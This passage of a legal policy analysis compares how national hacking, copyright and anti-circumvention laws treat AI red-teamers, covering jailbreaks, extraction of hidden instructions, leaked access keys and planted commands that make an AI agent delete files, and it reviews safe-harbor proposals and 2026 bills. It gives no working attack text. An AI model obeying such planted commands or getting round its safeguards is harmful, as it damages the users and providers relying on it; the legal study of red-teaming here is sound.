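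A red-teamer might also cite *Bignell* and argue that she only asked for something and the model gave it to her. That argument is weak, because the police operator in that case was a person with his own authority, whereas a model is software that she causes to run.

A red-teamer who jailbreaks a model from her own account therefore probably does not commit an offense under section 1, but confidence in that conclusion is low, and there seems to be no reported British decision on the point. The prosecution would have a better case if she extracted hidden instructions, because those are data already held in the computer and their owner has refused consent to their output.

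The fourth test case, using someone else's access key, is easier. Someone who uses a leaked key very probably commits an offense under the Act, as she does in the United States. Parliament passed the Act after the failed prosecution of Robert Schifreen and Steve Gold, who had used another person's password to get into British Telecom's Prestel service. The House of Lords had held in 1988, two years before the Act, that forgery law did not cover what they had done.

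Borrowing a key from a willing colleague is riskier in Britain than in the United States, because consent must come from someone entitled to control access. A colleague whose contract forbids sharing the key probably cannot give that consent. A borrower who knows about that rule probably commits an offense in Britain, but probably not in the United States. If she honestly believed her colleague could lend the key, she does not commit the British offense, which requires knowing that the access is unauthorized and not merely being reckless about it.

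### Impairment and hacking tools

Section 3 carries up to ten years in prison. It applies when someone does something they know is unauthorized, intending to impair a computer or program, hinder access to data or make data less reliable. Recklessness about those effects is also enough, and the impairment can be temporary.

A prosecutor could argue that a jailbreak temporarily impairs a content filter, especially since the UK's Computer Misuse Act treats part of a program as a program. This argument seems weak, because the filter keeps running normally and only gives the wrong result for one message. A planted instruction that makes a stranger's AI agent delete files fits section 3 of the Act much better. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager flooded his former employer with emails. The High Court reasoned that the owner of a mailbox consents to ordinary mail but not to mail sent to disrupt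 the system. A court could treat a hidden command to an email assistant the same way.

Section 3A makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to make or supply a hacking tool or other article intending it for use in a computer misuse offense, to supply one believing it is likely to be used in such an offense, or to obtain one intending to use it that way. "Article" includes data, so copying a leaked access key in order to use it can be a crime even before the person logs in. The comparable CFAA offense covers passwords and similar information, but not hacking programs generally.

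The prosecution's first problem would be showing that people who use a jailbreak program commit an offense at all. If they do, the author's beliefs about her audience matter. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider whether the tool has widespread legitimate uses, and whether the author gave it to a closed, vetted list of security professionals or posted it openly. The second factor could count against academics who follow good scientific practice, because they commonly post their code for anyone to check.

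### Good faith in British prosecutions

In 2004 Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, donated to a tsunami appeal through a website and came to suspect that the site was fraudulent. He tested it by adding a few characters to its web address that could have exposed other folders. The site was genuine, and in 2005 a magistrates' court convicted him under section 1 and fined him £400.

Glen Mangham was sentenced to eight months in prison for breaking into Facebook's computers, although he said he had meant to report the flaws he found. Facebook spent $200,000 responding. The Court of Appeal reduced the sentence to four months, so his motive was relevant to his punishment but did not excuse the offense.

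British prosecutors can decline a case in the public interest, but their guidance, unlike the US Justice Department's policy, does not list good-faith research as a factor. They do consider financial gain and harm to the victim, which should help most academics. They also consider whether the suspect took sophisticated steps to hide their identity, which could hurt a red-teamer who works under false names. In England and Wales, a company can also bring its own criminal prosecution, though the Director of Public Prosecutions can take it over and stop it.

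The UK Parliament has written a research defense before. The Data Protection Act 2018 makes it a crime to re-identify people from anonymized data without permission, but protects anyone who does so to test the anonymization. The tester must reasonably believe the test is in the public interest, intend no damage or distress, and notify the regulator or the data's controller, within 72 hours where feasible. The defense does not apply to the Computer Misuse Act, but it shows that such a rule can be drafted.

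### British reform in 2026

The UK government long resisted a similar defense for hacking. In 2025, science minister Patrick Vallance rejected two amendments because he thought criminals could use them as a loophole (Computer Weekly's *Vallance rejects latest charge to reform UK hacking laws*). That December, security minister Dan Jarvis promised a defense for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities and comply with safeguards (Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act*).

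In February 2026, Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer proposed in Parliament that, within a year of a cybersecurity bill becoming law, ministers review whether a defense was needed (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). On March 4, the House of Lords debated an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would have protected acts necessary to detect or prevent crime, or justified by the public interest. The bill separately contained a narrow scheme for testing image models.

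Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) reproduces the objections. Baroness Coffey accepted the first part but thought people used "public interest" to justify too much. Lord Fuller called the amendment a "hackers' charter" and warned that it would give people who automate attacks with AI a ready excuse. That excuse might not help them much, since someone running mass attacks for money would struggle to persuade a jury that she was serving the public. But Fuller identified a real problem, because conduct that is proportionate when one person tests one system may not be when an agent tests thousands.

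The government announced in the King's Speech in May 2026 that it would amend the Act. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported, citing people briefed on the plans, that the defense would cover only scanning internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, without confirming that it was real. They would also have to do the work personally, be British nationals, and hold accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council, which only about 300 people then had. The proposals did not address AI agents.

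This defense for scanning would be almost useless to AI red-teamers. They can only find out whether a jailbreak works by sending the prompt and reading the answer, and the proposal forbids that confirmation step. A foreign doctoral student at a British university would not qualify for the defense even when scanning.

The same reforms would introduce Cybercrime Risk Orders, which would let the authorities restrict what a suspected or convicted hacker may do, possibly before there is enough evidence to prosecute. Breaking the conditions could lead to prison. *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the government expects to introduce the orders in late 2027 or early 2028. Police want them for people like the two young men who hacked London's transport authority and were each sentenced to five and a half years. Having a clear legal defense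 in place by then would help researchers whom police mistake for criminal hackers.

In the summer, the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform* still described the National Security Bill, which is to contain the reform, as forthcoming. By early December, there was no public sign that the defense had become law.

### Germany

Section 202a of the German Criminal Code is narrower than the British offense. It punishes a person who, without authorization, overcomes security to gain access to data that are not meant for her and are specially secured against unauthorized access. The maximum sentence is three years. A subscriber who jailbreaks a model can argue that a content filter does not specially secure any data against access, and that the model's answer did not exist until the model generated it. She probably commits no offense, and that conclusion is somewhat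 more certain than in Britain.

German courts have been much less forgiving about passwords. In the Modern Solution case, an IT expert found a plain-text database password in a company's e-commerce software. He used the password, discovered that customers' data were exposed, and made the problem public. A court fined him €3,000 in January 2024, and his appeal failed that November. A red-teamer who tries a leaked access key can expect similar treatment.

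Section 202b of the German Criminal Code covers intercepting data. Section 202c covers preparing that offense, or unauthorized access to data under section 202a, by obtaining or distributing passwords or programs whose purpose is to commit it. The Federal Constitutional Court held in 2009 that the ban on programs does not cover a tool merely because criminals could also use it. This should give a general testing program more protection than it has under British law, where the offense can depend on what the supplier believes others will do with it.

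In *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, a paper from the German Informatics Society, Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues (2026) object that sections 202a to 202c apply regardless of the researcher's motive. They report that volunteers who fear prosecution often send their findings through the federal cybersecurity office or the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, instead of telling the company directly. Some even report themselves to the authorities.

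Germany's Justice Ministry published a draft bill in 2024 under which access would not have counted as unauthorized if the person intended to find a security gap and report it to the operator, the manufacturer or the cybersecurity office, and if the access was necessary to find the gap. The governing coalition collapsed that November, before parliament had passed the bill. The next coalition promised legal certainty for security research in its coalition agreement, but in August 2026 Petersen and colleagues were still urging it to act.

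British companies told The Record that their German competitors work under a less restrictive law. The German offense is narrower because it requires a person to overcome a security barrier, but a German researcher who overcomes one has no more of a statutory defense than a British researcher.

### Belgium, Portugal and the Netherlands

Belgium introduced a statutory protection in 2023 and now has it in the law that implements the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive. The researcher does not need the owner's permission, but she must meet these conditions:

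- She acts without fraudulent intent or a wish to cause harm.
- She sends a first notice to the organization responsible and to Belgium's cybersecurity center within 24 hours of discovering the flaw, and a full report within 72 hours.
- She does no more than is necessary and proportionate to verify the flaw.
- She publishes nothing about it without the center's agreement.

Systems belonging to certain sensitive bodies, such as the intelligence services, require a written agreement beforehand.

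The ban on publishing without agreement is a serious drawback for an academic, whose job is to publish. But she may not need the protection for an ordinary jailbreak. Belgian law has long treated insiders who exceed their access more leniently than outsiders, punishing them only if they act with fraudulent or harmful intent. A court could reasonably treat a paying subscriber as an insider.

Portugal added a protection for security researchers to its cybercrime law in December 2025. The researcher's only aim must be to identify vulnerabilities that she did not create and to improve security by disclosing them. She may receive her normal pay but may not seek any other economic advantage, so it is unclear whether the law protects bug-bounty hunters. As soon as she finds a vulnerability, she must report it to the system's owner, the national cybersecurity center, and whoever is responsible for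 any personal data she obtained. Her methods must be proportionate, must not interrupt the service or damage data, and must comply with data protection law. She must keep the data she obtained confidential and delete it within ten days of the vulnerability being fixed.

Portugal also rules out techniques including denial-of-service attacks, phishing, password theft and social engineering. Albert and colleagues, writing about American law, pointed out that a jailbreak resembles social engineering. A Portuguese court would probably apply the term only to deceiving people, but a red-teamer who tells a chatbot a false story can't be sure of that.

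The Netherlands leaves the treatment of researchers to prosecutors and judges. Dutch law makes it a crime to intrude into a computer intentionally and unlawfully. Ways of intruding include breaking security, using a false key, and pretending to be someone entitled to enter, so the offense easily covers using a leaked access key. Under the prosecution service's guidance, most recently from 2020, prosecutors ask whether the researcher served an important public interest, acted proportionately, and could have used a less intrusive method.

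Dutch courts ask similar questions. In 2013, a court fined the politician Henk Krol €750 after he used someone else's password to show that a medical laboratory's records were poorly protected. The court accepted that he had exposed a real problem, but thought he had looked at more records than necessary and gone to the media too quickly.

### Japan, Australia and India

Japan's Unauthorized Computer Access Act comes close to putting Orin Kerr's authentication test into a statute. It prohibits entering another person's identification code, such as a password, into a computer that restricts access by checking such codes. It also prohibits sending other information or commands that get past that restriction. An ordinary jailbreak doesn't bypass an identity check, so the Act probably doesn't cover it. Tricking a service into treating an account as vetted is probably prohibited.

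The Act excludes using a code with the consent of the person it belongs to. Borrowing a colleague's key is therefore probably not unauthorized access in Japan, even though the provider's contract forbids it.

Japan separately punishes anyone who, without a legitimate reason, creates malware for use on other people's computers. In 2024, a Tokyo court gave a suspended prison sentence to a man who had used chatbots to help write ransomware. A red-teamer who gets a model to produce malware should therefore be able to show that she never meant to use it on anyone.

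Australia's federal Criminal Code prohibits unauthorized access to data that an access control system restricts. The Code also states that an ulterior purpose alone does not make access unauthorized, a point on which American courts disagreed until *Van Buren*.

Under India's Information Technology Act, a person who accesses a computer without the owner's permission can owe compensation whatever her motive, but she commits a crime only if she acts dishonestly or fraudulently. An honest researcher therefore has a defense to a criminal charge, though she may still have to pay for the harm she causes.

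| Country | Must the person get past a security barrier? | Are hacking tools illegal? | What protection does good faith give? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No | Yes, depending on intent or belief | None in statute; motive can affect charging and sentence |
| Germany | Yes | Yes, if made for crime | None in statute; reform stalled |
| Belgium | No | Yes, depending on purpose | Statutory protection with reporting deadlines |
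| Portugal | No | Yes, depending on purpose | Statutory protection that excludes some techniques |
| Netherlands | No | Yes, depending on purpose | Prosecution guidance and a similar test in court |
| Japan | Yes, one that checks identity | Mainly passwords and malware | No general research defense |
| Australia | Yes, for the restricted-data offense | Yes, with intent to commit an offense | No general research defense |
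| India | No | Helping someone gain unlawful access is covered | No crime without dishonesty or fraud |

### Harmful output and security flaws

The Belgian and Portuguese protections, the German draft and the British proposal all concern vulnerabilities or security gaps. Like the US Justice Department's policy, they clearly cover research on leaks of stored data but may not cover studies of bias.

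A jailbreak that produces malware probably counts as exposing a vulnerability, at least in Belgium. The NIS2 directive defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and EU law defines cyber threats to include events that could harm users of a system or other people. Bias is much harder to fit within these definitions. The reporting rules also don't suit studies of bias, because it appears gradually over thousands of answers and it is unclear when a 24-hour deadline would start.

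Protections that depend on a researcher's intent or on the public interest are more useful for research that isn't about security flaws. India's requirement of dishonesty applies whatever the researcher studies. The Dutch guidance is about security flaws, but a judge could ask the same questions about a study of discrimination.

### Digital locks under European and British law

Article 6 of the EU's 2001 Copyright Directive requires member states to prohibit circumventing effective technological measures and dealing in tools for doing so. A measure qualifies if it is designed to prevent or restrict acts the copyright owner has not authorized, and achieves this through an access control, a protection process such as encryption, or a copy control.

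In *Nintendo v PC Box* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that anti-circumvention law protects only measures aimed at preventing acts that require the copyright owner's authorization, and that the protection must be proportionate. This holding is closer to *Chamberlain* than to *MDY*. A provider suing a jailbreaker in Europe would therefore need to show that its filter is aimed at preventing copying or another act that copyright controls, and a filter against weapons instructions has no obvious connection to such acts.

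A different directive, from 2009, covers software. It requires remedies against people who distribute, or hold for commercial purposes, any means whose sole intended purpose is to help remove or circumvent a program's technical protection. This requirement does not cover the act of circumvention or tools with any other genuine purpose. The directive also gives lawful users of a copy of a program the right to observe, study and test how it works, and contracts cannot take this right away. Customers of a hosted model have no copy, so the right does not help them.

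British law also treats software separately from other works. In the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, section 296 covers tools for circumventing protection on software, and sections 296ZA to 296ZF cover circumvention and tools for other works. A person who circumvents a measure faces only a civil claim, while commercial dealing in tools can be a crime. The Act has an exception for cryptography research that does not harm the copyright owner, but none for AI testing. Both the Act and the EU directive provide ways for people to ask for help when a digital lock stops them from using certain copyright exceptions. Neither has a proceeding like the American triennial rulemaking.

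Britain gives copyright to some computer-generated works that have no human author, although the government has consulted on abolishing this protection. The rule slightly weakens the best argument red-teamers have in the United States, that a jailbroken answer has no copyright. In Britain, the copyright belongs to whoever made the arrangements necessary to create the work. If that is the user who wrote the prompt, the provider cannot complain that she circumvented protection on her own work. If it is the provider, its claim is more plausible than in the United States, but it would still have to show that a content filter is a protected measure.

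Hidden instructions remain the most exposed target, because the connection to copyright that *Nintendo* requires would be easier to prove.

### When the tester, provider and server are in different countries

If a researcher in Brussels attacks a San Francisco company's model while it is running on a server in London, Belgian, American and British law may all apply. Belgium's protection excuses her only under Belgian law.

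The Computer Misuse Act applies to a section 1 offense if there is a "significant link" with the UK, such as the person or the target computer being there. A red-teamer doesn't have to know that the target server is in London, because the Act does not require her intent to concern any particular computer. The Crown Prosecution Service suggests that activity merely passing through a server in England or Wales could be enough, but a court might reject this because it is broader than the links the Act lists for section 1. Nationality can be the link for a British national who acts abroad, but only if the act was also a crime where she did it.

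The CFAA similarly covers computers outside the United States if their use affects American commerce or communication. Conversely, an American red-teamer who jailbreaks a model hosted in Britain can fall under British law, and a defense based on *Van Buren* will not help in a British court.

A foreign law can apply to a researcher who never faces trial abroad. Extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, which should help a researcher in Belgium who met every condition of Belgian law. British courts can also refuse extradition when a trial at home would be fairer. In 2018, the High Court blocked the extradition of Lauri Love, whom the United States accused of breaking into government computers, partly for that reason and partly because of his health.

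Within the EU, the protection is weaker. A court that receives a European arrest warrant for computer-related crime does not check whether the act is an offense in its own country if the maximum sentence in the issuing country is at least three years. Section 202a of the German criminal code has a maximum of three years. In principle, Germany could therefore request the surrender of a researcher whose work was lawful in Belgium, although Belgium could refuse if she did the work on its territory. A prosecutor seems very unlikely to seek a warrant for a case that would probably end in a small fine.

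Written permission from the provider to test its own systems is more useful across borders than any national safe harbor. The hacking laws of all these countries depend in some way on the absence of authorization, so permission helps wherever the server is. A researcher without it should at least ask the provider which countries her requests may reach, since she cannot see this from her own computer.

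## Proposals to protect AI red-teamers by law

Legislators could make some red-teaming lawful without the provider's permission, or require providers to permit it. The main proposals differ in whom they would bind and what red-teaming they would leave open to legal liability.

| Protection | Whom it would bind | What it would leave exposed |
|---|---|---|
| A narrower CFAA | Federal prosecutors and companies suing under the CFAA | Use of leaked keys; claims under contracts, state law and Section 1201 |
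| A research defense in the CFAA | Federal prosecutors, and companies too if it covers civil suits | People who cannot show a research purpose; claims under other laws |
| A permanent exception to Section 1201 | Prosecutors and companies using Section 1201 | Claims under the CFAA and contracts |
| A wider charging policy | Federal prosecutors, until the Justice Department changes it | Lawsuits and state prosecutions |
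| Approval of testers by a regulator | Whoever the statute names | Everyone without approval |
| A duty on developers to permit testing | The developers it covers | Claims by other people; researchers who do not qualify |
| A company's own promise | The company that makes it | Claims by other people; prosecution for conduct beyond the permission |

A wider charging policy would be the quickest of these proposals to adopt but also the easiest to reverse, because the Justice Department could extend its 2022 policy to all good-faith AI research, and later withdraw that extension, without Congress.

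### Narrowing the CFAA or adding a defense

Congress has considered narrowing the CFAA before. Aaron's Law, a 2013 bill named after Aaron Swartz, would have removed the phrase "exceeds authorized access" and defined unauthorized access as obtaining information by knowingly circumventing a technological or physical measure meant to keep unauthorized people from obtaining it. The bill never passed, but the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren* later achieved part of what the sponsors wanted.

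A new version could settle the question that the Supreme Court left open in footnote 8, because a contract or a lawyer's letter alone could no longer make access unauthorized. But the 2013 wording would not clearly protect a subscriber who jailbreaks a model, because a provider could still argue that its content filter is a technological measure that keeps people from information. A bill written today would need to state that limits on what a model will tell a logged-in user do not count as such measures.

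Narrowing the statute protects people whatever their motives, so a journalist or a curious teenager would benefit as much as a professor. So would someone who jailbreaks a model to write malware, though prosecutors could still charge them for using the malware.

Under a research defense, the conduct would remain illegal, but a person who did it for good-faith research would not be liable. The defense could therefore cover acts that Congress would not want to legalize for everyone, such as returning after a ban to check whether the provider has fixed a dangerous flaw. But a researcher might have to hire a lawyer, and perhaps lose her computers to a police search, before any court considers why she acted. Belgium and Portugal have nonetheless chosen protections that depend on the researcher's purpose and conduct.

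Washington State's 2016 cybercrime law combines both approaches. It defines access without authorization much as Aaron's Law did, and it excludes both breaches of terms of service and "white hat security research". This shows that American legislators can agree on such a text. However, the research exclusion covers only work on security flaws, and a state law does not prevent federal prosecution.

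### A permanent exception to Section 1201

Congress could also widen the permanent exception for security testing in Section 1201(j), which requires the permission of the computer's owner or operator. In a 2017 study, the Copyright Office recommended that Congress consider easing that requirement and broadening the definition of security testing. Congress has made neither change.

A permanent exception would only slightly help subscribers who jailbreak hosted models, since Section 1201 probably does not cover what they do. It would matter more to people who study AI products they have bought. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that, even after the Copyright Office's 2024 decision, Section 1201 probably still prohibits breaking encryption for AI research that is not about security. For example, a researcher who wanted to know whether the model inside a talking toy gives boys and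 girls different advice might first have to break the toy's encryption.

Legislation could also protect people who write testing tools. The triennial rulemaking can't exempt tools, but Congress can, and the existing statutory exception for security testing already allows people to make and share tools for the testing it covers.

The Hacking Policy Council, which supported the 2024 petition, has also asked for protection for organizations that share findings about AI failures. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects organizations that exchange cybersecurity information, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy saw its renewal as a chance to extend that protection to AI failures. This would let a company warn its competitors about a discriminatory model with less legal risk, but it would not protect the researcher who discovered the discrimination.

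### What a company can promise

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) includes a draft commitment for AI companies to adopt. A company that adopted it would agree not to sue or threaten researchers who follow the company's disclosure policy. It would also treat their work as authorized under the CFAA and similar state laws, bring no DMCA claims for circumvention, and waive any terms of service that forbid the research.

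In return, the researcher would test only the systems the company had listed and report flaws promptly. She would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If she came across other people's data, she would stop, report the problem and delete her copies.

The promise would cover any model behavior that the company's usage policy forbids, so studies of hate speech would qualify as well as studies of data leaks. Longpre and colleagues insist that the company not be the sole judge of a researcher's good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time. The paper also proposes a separate promise to protect researchers' accounts from suspension.

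OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbor to academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues still found its scope somewhat unclear. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection, and urged policymakers to make a safe harbor a top priority.

In January 2026, HackerOne turned the idea into a standard statement for companies that use its platform. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, the statement covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards and research on unintended outputs. HackerOne recommends the AI statement but companies must opt in, whereas its older statement on security research is on by default for new programs. A company that has adopted the AI statement can switch it off only through HackerOne.

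Under HackerOne's guidance, a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and may not withdraw protection retroactively. If the company and the researcher disagree, they should look to common research practices. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), companies that adopt the framework also grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service. But adopting it does not add any systems to a company's program, so a researcher still has to check that the program covers the model she wants to test.

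A company's private promise to a researcher can also help protect the researcher from prosecution. Because a computer's owner can authorize anyone to use it, a prosecutor would struggle to prove unauthorized access under the CFAA if the researcher stayed within the company's permission. Permission also protects researchers under Section 1201, but only for works the company controls.

A company can also choose not to report a researcher. GitHub, which hosts software code, promises not to notify law enforcement about accidental or good-faith violations of its bug bounty policy.

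Prosecutors do not have to accept a company's view of what its permission covered, and some crimes do not depend on permission at all. If a red-teamer gets an image model to produce child sexual abuse material, the company's consent does not make the image legal. The company also cannot waive other people's claims. Companies that adopt HackerOne's framework promise to support researchers against such claims, but that support does not have to include paying for a lawyer. In the version by Longpre and colleagues, the company promises only to make it known that the researcher acted in good faith.

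### The federal bills of 2026

Members of Congress made four broad proposals in 2026 to regulate the developers of the most capable models. All four would lead to more testing, but none appears to protect an outsider who attacks a model without permission.

In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would create a federal center to develop voluntary standards for defending against jailbreaks, prompt injection and model extraction, and to support red-teaming with allied countries. Large developers would have to hire government-licensed auditors. The draft's table of contents lists sections on these auditors and on whistleblowers, but none on independent researchers.

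Under a proposal summarized by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, licensed auditors would be immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, and companies could not retaliate against employees or contractors who lawfully report problems. A contractor who jailbreaks a model and reports the result could therefore be protected, but a customer who did the same would not be.

The draft defined a "critical safety incident" to include any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures, which might even have made companies warier of outsiders. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the definition, unlike those in state laws, did not require actual harm. A researcher's successful jailbreak could arguably have counted as an incident.

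Obernolte and Trahan dropped that wording from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced in July. The bill would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers would also have to retain a licensed assessor. Applicants for a license would have to prove they are independent of the AI industry and submit their testing methods for approval. These requirements are sensible for an official assessor, but they would not help a graduate student who tests models through a $20 subscription.

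In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Trahan has since revised the bill.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares this revised version with two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models.

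Such a regulator would presumably want to hear from outside researchers, who often find flaws that a company's own staff missed. But a researcher who reported a flaw might have to explain how she got around the safeguards, and the provider could use her explanation as evidence against her. A short section barring hacking and circumvention claims over good-faith testing would solve much of this problem. The sponsors will have an opportunity to add one, because all of these proposals lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them.

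### The state bills

The states have not filled the gap in legal protection. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviews ten bills from seven states, including measures already enacted in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of the ten makes researchers liable for anything or gives them a safe harbor.

Disclose.io is mainly concerned with people who use a model to test other systems, rather than people who attack the model itself. It fears that developers will refuse more security-related requests because the bills require them to plan for catastrophic cyberattacks. Most of the bills apply only to risks of more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and no ordinary security test comes close to that. But a company has to decide what its model may do before it knows what a user intends. Disclose.io presents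 this effect as an inference and acknowledges that AI companies were refusing such requests before the bills existed.

A Michigan bill refers to a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" but does not address whether the target's owner consented. Connecticut's law, by contrast, defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorized or exceeds authorization and that impairs data or a system, so an authorized test falls outside the definition.

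Disclose.io recommends Connecticut's definition to other legislators, while noting that it is not a safe harbor. The definition helps a security tester whose client has hired her to attack the client's network with a model's help, but not a red-teamer who attacks the model without its developer's permission, because the definition requires permission.

### Requiring developers to permit testing

A duty on developers would give researchers the permission they lack. The closest existing example is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it.

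Under the code's safety chapter, companies with the most capable models agree to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to those models. They also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against the evaluators for testing the models or publishing what they find. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which generally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days.

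This promise offers researchers better terms than anything in the American bills, especially because it protects publication and accounts as well as barring lawsuits. Its main limitation is that companies choose the evaluators, although they must publish their criteria. A red-teamer who has not applied, or whom the company has rejected, cannot rely on it.

American law contains a narrower precedent for overriding a company's terms. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids certain standard contract terms that stop customers from publishing reviews of a product, but it doesn't give customers a right to jailbreak the product first. Congress could go further and make terms that forbid good-faith safety testing unenforceable. This would address breach of contract, the legal risk that researchers mention most often, without requiring companies to provide free access or respond to researchers.

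### Britain's approval of image-model testers

Some tests are illegal even if the developer agrees to them. Making an indecent image of a child is a serious crime in Britain, and the law covers realistic computer-generated images. A tester who finds that an image model will produce one has already made an illegal image. Longpre and colleagues recommended that governments create safe harbors for responsible testing of illegal content.

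In November 2025, the UK government proposed using the Crime and Policing Bill to let ministers authorize AI developers and child-protection organizations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce child sexual abuse images. The scheme would also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

The bill appears to have become law in spring 2026, but a tester has no protection until further regulations are in force and she has the necessary authorization.

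Advance approval makes sense for material that is illegal to possess, because the government has good reason to control who makes it, where they store it and when they destroy it. It would work badly for ordinary jailbreaks. People find new ones every day, often by accident, and the model might be replaced while a researcher waited months for approval.

The scheme also deals with crimes involving images, not access to computers, so an approved organization that wanted to test another company's hosted model would still need that company's permission. Without it, the organization could face a claim for breach of contract or a charge under the Computer Misuse Act.

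### Objections to a safe harbor

Critics fear that criminals will describe themselves as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection they propose would depend on what a person did, which a court could check afterwards. Someone who sold stolen data or ignored the disclosure rules would not qualify. This is a good answer for cases that reach court, but many attackers are anonymous and are never taken there. A provider that sees suspicious prompts still can't tell whether they come from a researcher or a fraudster. It should therefore remain free to block an attack in progress, even if it must later restore a researcher's account and cannot sue them.

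Good faith is also hard to judge. HackerOne says the two sides should look to common practice, but this works less well for AI than for traditional security research because AI practices are still unsettled. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers disagreed about basic matters, including whether to warn a company before publishing and whether to release the prompts they used.

Legislators could reduce this difficulty by relying more on conditions that a court can check. For example, a law could protect someone who used her own account, paid for her queries, avoided other people's data and reported what she found within a set time. A few undeserving people would meet those conditions, but they would not have done much harm.

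A ban on lawsuits would burden providers very little, since they hardly ever bring them, while a duty to review applications and provide access would require staff and computing power. Longpre and colleagues suggest that some companies already have a backlog of applications from researchers. They propose letting universities and nonprofits approve researchers instead, and holding those organizations responsible for any misuse of the access they grant. Meta has used a similar arrangement, with the University of Michigan as intermediary, to share social media data.

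Delegation could still favor insiders, particularly if companies chose only a few well-known universities as partners. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its research programs. According to Johnson, OpenAI vets the members of its red-teaming network and decides which of them to use for each project. Such programs can produce excellent work, but a company is unlikely to choose its harshest critics.

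Licensing by a regulator would reduce the company's influence but create another group of insiders. That group can be small, as in Britain's plan to limit its proposed hacking defense to accredited professionals. Protection based on conduct is fairer because a student or an artist can follow the same rules as an established laboratory. A licensing system would probably not have covered Gary Marcus and Reid Southen's study of Midjourney, for example, because Southen was a film artist.
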